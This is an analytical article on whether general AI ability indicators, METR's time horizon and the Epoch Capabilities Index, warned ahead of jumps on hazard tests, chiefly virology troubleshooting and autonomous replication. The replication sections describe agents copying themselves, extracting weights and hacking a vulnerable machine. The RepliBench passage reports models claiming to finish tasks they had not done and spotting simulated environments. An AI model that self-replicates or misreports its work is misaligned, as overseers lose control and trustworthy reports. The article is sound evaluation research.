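# Did general measures of AI agent ability give early warning of past jumps in hazardous capabilities?

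## General indicators, hazard tests and how lead time is counted

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test new AI models for dangerous abilities. These include troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, attacking computer systems, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there. A hazard test measures one such ability. Its designers typically write questions or tasks, score a model by the share it gets right and, where they can afford it, have human experts take the same test.

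A hazard test can only describe a model that already exists. Anyone who wants to prepare beforehand, by restricting access to a model or repairing vulnerable software, needs an earlier sign. Some researchers look for one in general indicators, which are single measures of broad AI ability not designed for a particular hazard. Two widely followed indicators are the time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. Both have risen fairly steadily, which makes it tempting to extrapolate them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks that can track and forecast capabilities matter for managing risk because many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards by measured capabilities.

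Whether the hope is justified is largely a question about dates, and the answer can change with small choices about which dates to compare.

### The METR time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives a model a stated probability of success, usually 50% or 80%. It is commonly misread as the time a model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, explains that the human time only gauges difficulty and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

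For the measurement, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks: 66 single-step actions that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). A mid-length one is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to rely on their own estimates.

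An AI agent, meaning a model together with the software that gives it tools, then attempts each task about eight times. Automatic scoring turns every attempt into a success or a failure. To these results the researchers fit a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are parameters fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is h · exp(−ln 4 / β).

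Suppose an invented agent succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The log-odds of those rates are about +1.21, 0 and −1.21. Each step multiplies task length by four, and ln 4 is 1.39, so β is 1.21 / 1.39, or 0.87. The 50% horizon is 60 minutes. The 80% horizon is 60 · exp(−1.39 / 0.87), about 12 minutes.

That ratio of five is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly the same doubling time (204 days against 207). Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expressed the gap as a delay of about 14 months between models succeeding at a task half the time and later models succeeding 80% of the time. Moving from one success rate to the other can therefore shift a forecast date by more than a year.

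Finally, the researchers estimate the trend by regressing the logarithm of h on each model's release date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. For 2019 to 2025, they estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

A fit to four models shows how lead time is calculated. The horizons below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated them on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the other two.

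| Model | Release | Days since first release | 50% horizon, minutes | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 |

The mean day is 122 and the mean base-2 log of the horizon is 7.22. The products of each model's deviations from these two means sum to 369.9, and the squared deviations in days sum to 44,490. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.0083 doublings a day, so the horizon doubled about every 120 days.

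Four points are far too few to rely on, and each is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The doubling time also depends on which years are included. On the same enlarged suite, METR gave doubling times of about 197 days since 2019 (with older estimates filling in the early models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, those three rates give roughly 19, 37 and 93 hours a year later.

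The time horizon scale is in dispute. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that doubling times are robust but individual horizons are less so. METR has also marked results above 16 hours on the suite as unreliable since May 2026. An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

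For hazards, subject matter is a more awkward limit, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different absolute lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a model can complete two-hour virology tasks. For cyberattacks, by contrast, the indicator is arguably not fully separate from the hazard, because it already includes some cybersecurity tasks.

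### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks stop being useful once models score near 100%, often within a few years, and two models may never have taken the same one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way round both problems. If an old model and a middling model share an easy benchmark, and the middling model shares a hard one with a new model, the middling model links the two ends. With enough overlaps of this kind, one fit can place every model and every benchmark on the same line:

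score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do the tasks, while this fit estimates it from the models' scores.

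Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Many different scales fit the data equally well, because predictions stay the same if every C and D rises by the same amount, or if the line is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. They therefore set the benchmark WinoGrande to difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the line so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and includes only models with at least four benchmark results. The current version adds Bayesian modelling to express uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Each refit can slightly change the values of old models, so a replay has to use the data vintage, the version of a measurement that was public on the date in question.

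An ECI value means little without the benchmark scores it corresponds to. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at about 142, with scores of 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems (OTIS Mock AIME) and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also fitted a formula to convert a model's capability score, C, to METR's time horizon in minutes, horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58). For GPT-5, which has a C of 2.65, the formula gives about 181 minutes, while METR measured 138 on its original suite. The conversion explained 85% of the variation in log horizon among models held back from the fit. The two indicators therefore move closely together, so a warning from both is only slightly stronger evidence than a warning from one.

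Any single number averages over differences that may matter for a hazard. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. Epoch also computes a cyber score, starting from a joint refit that includes cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. That score measures one hazard, so it cannot stand in for a general indicator.

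Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial set of notes on the company's documentation, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and cautions against comparing its values with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits its trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests progress has sped up.

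### The two warning rules

An event is the first time a model crosses a stated level on a hazard test or scores well above that test's earlier trend. The level should come from the people who run the test or from an outside standard, such as the average expert score. Otherwise, an analyst who has seen the results could choose a level that puts the event after a warning.

An extrapolation warning is a forecast, made from data public at the time, whose central estimate puts an event within the next twelve months. The forecast must be based on a general indicator, because extrapolating from the hazard test's own past scores would test a different idea. A published forecast counts as a warning from its publication date. A forecast that nobody made but anyone could have calculated also counts, if the analyst marks it as a reconstruction. A reconstruction dates from the day the last figure it needs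 became public. It must use the headline trend that the indicator's publisher gave at the time, because an analyst with hindsight could easily pick a run of years that fits.

Such a forecast requires an estimate of the indicator value at which the hazard appears. Suppose that results from earlier models suggest that models reach the stated level on a cyber test at a 16-hour horizon, that the best public model is at 4 hours, and that horizons double every six months. The level is then two doublings away, so the forecast lead time is twelve months, which just qualifies. If models actually reach the level at 8 hours, the event will arrive after six months. An error of a factor of two in the estimated horizon always shifts the forecast by one doubling time.

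Many real extrapolations fail this rule. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031, which is too distant and not tied to any hazard test. Early in 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that METR soon put Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. Cotra's forecast looked less than twelve months ahead, but it gives no date for an event because it was not linked to a hazard test.

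A trend-break warning is a published general-indicator result clearly above its own earlier trend. A result qualifies if its publisher reports it as above that trend and supports this with a statistical test or a stated prediction. For example, Kwa and colleagues found o3 above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). A published slope ratio clearly above 1 also qualifies. If the publisher doesn't say whether the result is above the trend, the result's entire 95% interval must lie above the trend drawn from earlier public results. The warning dates from the day the result is published.

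Both kinds of warning stay open for twelve months. An extrapolation warning applies only to the hazard test it was issued for. A trend break is not tied to a particular hazard, so an event on any hazard test confirms it, which is a generous standard. Lead time is the date of the event minus the date of the first warning still open for it, and zero or a negative number means no warning. An event with no warning before it is a miss, and a warning with no event in the following twelve months is a false alarm.

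The timeline below is invented and has one of each.

| Date | What happens | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, year 1 | A forecaster extends a general indicator and expects a model to reach 50%, the stated level on Test A, in November | Extrapolation warning for Test A |
| 15 May, year 1 | A developer releases a model that crosses the stated level on Test B, for which no warning is open | Event and miss |
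| 10 September, year 1 | A developer releases a model that scores 54% on Test A | Event, with a lead time of 193 days |
| 10 January, year 2 | The publisher of a general index reports a result clearly above its earlier trend | Trend-break warning |
| 10 January, year 3 | A year has passed without an event on any hazard test | The trend-break warning becomes a false alarm |

### Three dates for one event

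The table counts the 193-day lead time to the model's release on 10 September, before anyone had run Test A on it. Suppose a laboratory first ran the test on 1 October and published the score on 20 November. The lead time would then be 214 days if counted to the first measurement and 264 days if counted to publication.

With a warning that early, the choice of end date changes only the length of the lead time. If the only warning had instead been a trend-break result for the same model, which METR or Epoch posted on 25 September, the lead time would be 56 days counted to publication of the hazard score and six days counted to its first measurement. Counted to release, it would be minus 15 days, so the event would be a miss.

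Lead times use the release date by default, because from that day people outside the company may be able to use the ability, whether or not anyone has measured it. Kwa and colleagues define release as the day the developer first publicly announces the model, which also works for models with restricted access. Even the release date somewhat overstates how much warning the indicators gave, since the developer had the model earlier. The date of first measurement still matters because it is the earliest anyone could have known about the ability, though testers often do not disclose it. The publication date matters because it is when everyone else found out.

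Warnings, by contrast, always count from publication. METR's chart is easy to misread on this point because it plots each horizon at the model's release date. It shows Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 18 November 2025, but METR did not add the model until 3 February 2026, eleven weeks later. Someone who dated the warning from the chart today would count eleven weeks of warning that nobody had at the time.

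### Leading and coincident indicators

The main difficulty with using general indicators as an alarm is that evaluators usually run the general measure and the hazard test on the same new model. If that model is much better than its predecessors, both scores rise with the same release. A general measure that moves this way is a coincident indicator and provides no lead time. A close correlation between the two scores shows that one could stand in for the other on a given model, but not whether either rose first.

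Publishing the general result before the hazard result can gain time, and this is sometimes possible. METR's update log lists o3 on the day of its release. But METR says a normal evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and it does not promise to cover every notable model. Its page listed three recent models without a time horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The ECI needs four benchmark results before it can score a model. Any time gained this way is only relative to when the hazard score is published, and the model may already be in use by then.

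The other way is to extrapolate from earlier models, which can give months of lead time before the dangerous model exists. This assumes that the general trend will continue and that the past relation between general ability and the hazard score will hold for the next model. The second assumption fails when a model scores well above the hazard test's own trend while the general indicator stays on trend, and this is probably the kind of jump people most want to be warned about.

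A trend break can also give early warning, but only about later models. On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted. This counts as a trend-break warning, open until 11 November 2027, but it gives no lead time for Claude Fable 5.2's own capabilities.

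## 2024 to 2025: virology troubleshooting passed experts before it was measured

In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit working on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety published a test of how well AI models help with practical virology. The best models scored well above human experts. The first model to outscore the typical expert had already been out for fourteen months.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

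The test has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each describes a laboratory scenario and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the designers wanted to measure tacit knowledge, which virologists pick up from colleagues and failed experiments more than from textbooks. They covered methods that could serve both beneficial and harmful research, along with closely related methods. They left out general molecular and cell biology and some virology that they judged too hazardous.

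Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. All had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the areas they had named as their specialties. They averaged 22.1%. The score may be this low partly because the multiple-response format requires test-takers to select every correct answer. SecureBio also points out that each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than expected. "Expert level" is therefore a modest standard in absolute terms, since a model could beat the average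 virologist and still get three questions in four wrong.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%.

### Fourteen months without a score

According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist at troubleshooting was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. Nobody could have known this at the time, because SecureBio's test did not exist yet. SecureBio recruited many of its question writers at the American Society of Virology's 43rd annual meeting in June 2024, so the first measurement must have come between that summer and April 2025.

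The date when a model first beat the virologists is a little uncertain, because SecureBio doesn't specify which version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it tested, and Google updated that model more than once during 2024. If SecureBio tested a later version, the date could be some months after February. SecureBio does specify that it tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscored 75% of the virologists. Even counting from that release, the ability went unreported for six months.

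Public evidence from the interval suggested, if anything, the opposite. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review from that December, described a RAND Corporation experiment in which 45 participants planned a hypothetical biological attack. Plans from groups with a language model and the internet did not score significantly better than plans from groups with the internet alone. The experiment measured planning rather than troubleshooting, so it wasn't wrong. But a reader who used it to judge what models knew about virology would have been about ten months out of date.

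The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran private tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first model to outperform human experts at written laboratory troubleshooting to mid-2024. This supports a crossing in 2024 with different questions and experts. On troubleshooting questions that included images, however, the institute first saw models beat experts in mid-2025, more than a year after Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the median virologist on a test where two thirds of the questions have images. The institute based its image questions on problems a novice would meet, and its experts scored between 42% and 64%, so models needed a higher score to beat them than to beat the median virologist on the other test. The date when AI passed the experts evidently depends a good deal on which experts and questions are used. The institute's report covers models released up to October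 2025, so outsiders saw these results even later than SecureBio's.

### What the general indicators would have shown

METR first published the time horizon in March 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index came later that year. In February 2024, neither measure had a published series to extrapolate or a trend that a new result could break. The event counts as a miss because neither kind of warning preceded it. Even if METR's first publication had been a warning, it came about thirteen months after the event.

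Even if METR had been publishing time horizons all along, nobody would have reported a result above trend for the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. METR later put that version's horizon at 8.5 minutes, up from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, it should have reached about 12 minutes, which is within the 95% interval of 4 to 16 minutes. On METR's enlarged task suite, the two versions are nearly tied, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes.

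An extrapolation warning would have been no easier to produce, because nobody had earlier virology scores from which to estimate the horizon at which models match virologists. Nobody knew the expert score of 22.1% either until SecureBio measured it. Any general indicator, however good, would have faced the same obstacle.

There is also little reason to expect a time horizon of a few minutes to indicate what a model knows about virology. METR's tasks require an agent to take many steps, use tools and recover from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, they found that the agent had kept repeating failed actions in 12 and had abandoned the task too early in eight. Neither problem matters much when a model has to answer one question about a failed experiment. That requires broad knowledge of how such experiments go wrong, and models had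 absorbed much of it from text well before they could work unaided for an hour. SecureBio compares the result to the wisdom of crowds, since the models had in effect learned from hundreds of specialists, while each virologist had learned from a few.

Later models allow a direct comparison of the two measures. The virology scores below come from *Biological weapons development* on TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities. The time horizons come from METR's original suite.

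| Model | Release | Virology test | 50% time horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 289 |

The model with the shortest horizon has the lowest virology score and the one with the longest has the highest, but the order reverses in between. From o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon grew by 30% while the virology score fell by four points. The horizon estimates are imprecise, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval running from 59 to 252 minutes. Refusals may also have lowered some of the Claude scores, since SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a related test on high-concern pathogens. Still, someone tracking only the horizon in 2025 would have expected virology scores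 to rise steadily, but they did not rise for seven months.

### Would a broad knowledge index have done better?

A measure built from exam-style questions is a more natural candidate for early warning, because it is closer in form to the virology test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues that the virology results should not have surprised anyone, because models had been improving steadily in every scientific subject and the biological sciences were the easiest for them.

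Lennart Justen's 2025 study of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks offers some support for this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that leading models outperform experts on protocol development, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. If models are overtaking experts on many biology tests, a combined score should give some indication of how they will do on the next test. But Justen's study appeared after the virology test, so it could not have warned that models would pass experts at virology troubleshooting. It also covers only biology, so it is narrower than a general measure of ability.

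The difficulty is timing. The other results that AI Frontiers lists show how far apart the crossings were:

- On a test of the conceptual knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for experts.
- On ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78%, against 79% for experts.
- On BioLP-bench, a harder test of the same kind, o4-mini scored 34%, against 38% for experts.

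ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench seem most similar to the virology test, and models still scored just below experts on both in April 2025. A forecaster relying on them would have expected models to pass experts on the virology test more than a year later than they did. A forecaster relying on the weapons-knowledge test would have concluded that this was imminent or had already happened. Averaging all three into an index would have given an estimate somewhere in between, without a good basis for it.

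In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models first beat biology PhDs on about 280 open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, several months before they did so on troubleshooting. If the institute had published that result at once, it would have given early warning of the result on its own troubleshooting test. For SecureBio's test, the warning would have come at best a few weeks before Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions were about biology, so this would not have been a success for general indicators.

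### What forecasters expected

Experts did no better than the indicators. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). They asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, o3 already matched the top team. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late.

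The participants had good reason to take the question seriously, since the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Matching that team was harder than outperforming the median virologist, which Gemini 1.5 Pro had probably done before anyone filled in the survey.

These forecasts came from human judgement, so they don't count as warnings under either rule. The higher bar allows a second replay, this time with METR's measure already published. In March 2025, about four weeks before o3's release, Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. They had little confidence in the faster trend, which was based on seven models, so it isn't a clear break. The o3 result was a trend break, but METR posted it only on release day, so the lead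 time was zero at best. The result is therefore a miss under the higher bar too, though hardly an independent one, since it involves the same test.

### A climb with one large step

Models overtook the virologists gradually. AI Frontiers reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed 67% of them, and that GPT-4o, released three months later, outperformed 53%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 75th percentile, o1 the 89th and o3 the 95th (SecureBio's figure for o3 is 94%). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the autumn of 2024, when earlier models could already outperform most of the virologists.

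The best score rose from 33.6% in October 2024 to 52.0% in April 2026, or about one percentage point a month. The largest step was from o1, at 35% in December 2024, to o3, at 43.8% four months later. This was about twice the average pace, and the record then rose by only about four points over the next seven months. With so few earlier scores, it is hard to tell whether o3 broke the trend or reached a score that the trend would have produced somewhat later.

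A gradual climb is the easiest change to forecast. If SecureBio had been running its test in 2023, a trend line through the scores might well have given some warning that models would pass experts. General indicators gave no warning because nobody had yet measured either them or the hazard.

At least some models are now measured without that delay. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored the 52.0%, before its release. It outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Weaker models that anyone can download have also caught up with the experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts one of them, Code World Model, which was designed for programming, roughly level with the experts on the 101 text-only questions.

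### From test scores to laboratory work

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether any of this makes a person more capable in a laboratory. In the largest trial, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, chosen for their performance on biology benchmarks, ran without safety classifiers.

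Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Other results slightly favoured the language-model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and it was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis done after the fact, the researchers estimated that language models improved success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

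Results are stronger when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between interacting more with the model and succeeding in cell culture.

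Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say that how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk is an open question. The virology event is therefore best understood as a model passing experts on a test. It does not establish that novices gained a dangerous ability in February 2024.

Forecasters also misjudged the laboratory trial, but this time they overestimated the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast for the language-model group was a 27% success rate, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

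## 2023 to 2026: autonomous replication tests without an agreed crossing date

The virology test had a clear threshold, the average virologist's score. Autonomous replication has no human score to compare with, because humans can't copy themselves to another computer. Each group that tests for it has chosen its own definition. By the loosest definition, models had the ability in June 2024, but by the strictest, leading models still lacked it in early 2026.

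### Early tests with scores near zero

The strictest definition is also the oldest. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined this as the ability to do four things without help:

- make money;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
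- install itself on new systems and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

They did not require a model to escape from its developer, because they wanted the definition to be useful even if someone had already stolen the model's weights (its numerical parameters).

The researchers wrote 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a computer's files to retraining another language model to handle longer texts. They deliberately made every task easier than real replication, so an agent that could replicate in the wild should pass most or all of them. Four agents, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, attempted each task once and succeeded in nine of the 48 runs. The best agent finished four tasks, and no agent finished any of the other eight.

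Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, but would not say the same of the next generation, such as models trained with 100 times the effective computing power. They knew of no evidence that results on tasks like these improve continuously with scale. Without some continuous relation, a forecaster cannot use progress on a general indicator to predict when agents will be able to replicate.

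Google DeepMind ran similar tasks on its first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), agents built on the Pro and Ultra versions were not close to succeeding on most of them. In March 2024 DeepMind published a fuller account of the tests. It had also hired eight superforecasters to predict when models would reach some of the thresholds. Like the virology forecasts, those predictions came from human judgement, so they don't count as warnings from a general indicator.

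*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials of replication and adaptation tasks. A run of scores near zero is reassuring about the models tested, but it shows no trend to extrapolate. The tests were also small, which TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page gives as its reason for not tracking progress on the DeepMind and METR suites.

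### Copying to a machine the model can already use

In December 2024, a group at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that existing AI systems could already replicate themselves. In its tests, one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models succeeded in five.

Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and those of OpenAI and DeepMind comes from different definitions. In the Fudan test, a model had to create a running, separate copy of itself on a machine for which the researchers had supplied the credentials. It did not have to earn money or pay for computing power, so success falls well short of the 2023 definition.

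The group soon extended the test to 32 systems. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with only 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30%. From the models' release dates, the researchers inferred that the ability may have existed since June 2024, nine months before METR published its first time horizons. Under this definition, the event would therefore be a miss for much the same reason as the virology one.

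Pan and colleagues also compared their results with a measure of general ability, which is unusual among replication tests. They used each model's average score on LiveBench, a public benchmark covering reasoning, coding, mathematics, data analysis, language and instruction following. This average had a correlation of 0.694 with the replication success rate, so it accounts for about half the variance (0.694² is 0.48). No model with an average of 39 or below succeeded.

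The researchers chose the cut-off of 39 by looking at which models had succeeded, so it fits their data by construction. Testing it as an alarm level would require applying it to models that had not yet taken the replication test. The correlation also compares two scores for the same finished models, so it is not evidence of advance notice.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a different approach in April 2025 and split replication into parts. *RepliBench* covers four domains: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, extracting model weights from the place where they are stored, setting up a copy on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Within these are 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in all. The researchers tested five models. (AISI's *RepliBench* announcement counts seven models and, in its main text, 65 tasks.)

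The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest variants. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which makes it a forgiving measure. If a model's chance on a single attempt is p, and attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

Setting this to 50% gives p of about 7%, so a model could clear the 50% mark on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has an ability at all, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model could rely on that ability where one failed attempt might get it noticed.

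The five models could rent computing power from cloud providers and extract model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running, and all of them failed a simplified version of the identity checks that financial services use. AISI expected scores on the identity checks to rise substantially because image generation had improved since the tests. Some failures may not have reflected a lack of ability, because models sometimes reported finishing a task without doing anything, or identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

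AISI says that a model that cannot do all of the benchmark's component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do all of them may still fail to replicate. For example, if replication took four steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). The real figure could be higher if the model can retry a failed step, or lower if an early mistake makes later steps more likely to fail.

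The UK AI Security Institute reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 task families, and that two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. It did not name the models. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access to them. On TakeoverBench, the latest score for a named model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68%, with no update for 13 months.

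Other researchers, meanwhile, started new scales. *SOCK* (2025) appeared five months after RepliBench and combines the results of five tasks into an "R-score". Scores on one of these tests cannot be converted into scores on another, so they do not form a single series.

### Replication scores in 2026

In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research published the test that comes closest to a time series of named models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and install a working language model there, along with the software needed to run it as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the installed model answered requests. Agents running on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models had to install an openly available Qwen model instead of themselves, because outsiders do not have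 the weights of those companies' models.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among downloadable models, which did copy themselves, Qwen3.6-27B did best, also at 33%. These percentages exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. The target was easy, with a single weakness and no defences. The test goes further than Fudan's because the agent has to get its own access, but it still doesn't have to earn money or hide from anyone.

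### Did the time horizon rise first?

RepliBench scores can't be meaningfully compared with METR's time horizon, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model named above with both an overall score and a published horizon, and one point cannot show a relation. The anonymous AISI series allows a cruder check. Its success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%, which means the odds of success rose at least 28-fold. METR's horizon rose about 25-fold, from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. The two grew by similar amounts over similar years, but the endpoints alone don't show whether one rose earlier than the other.

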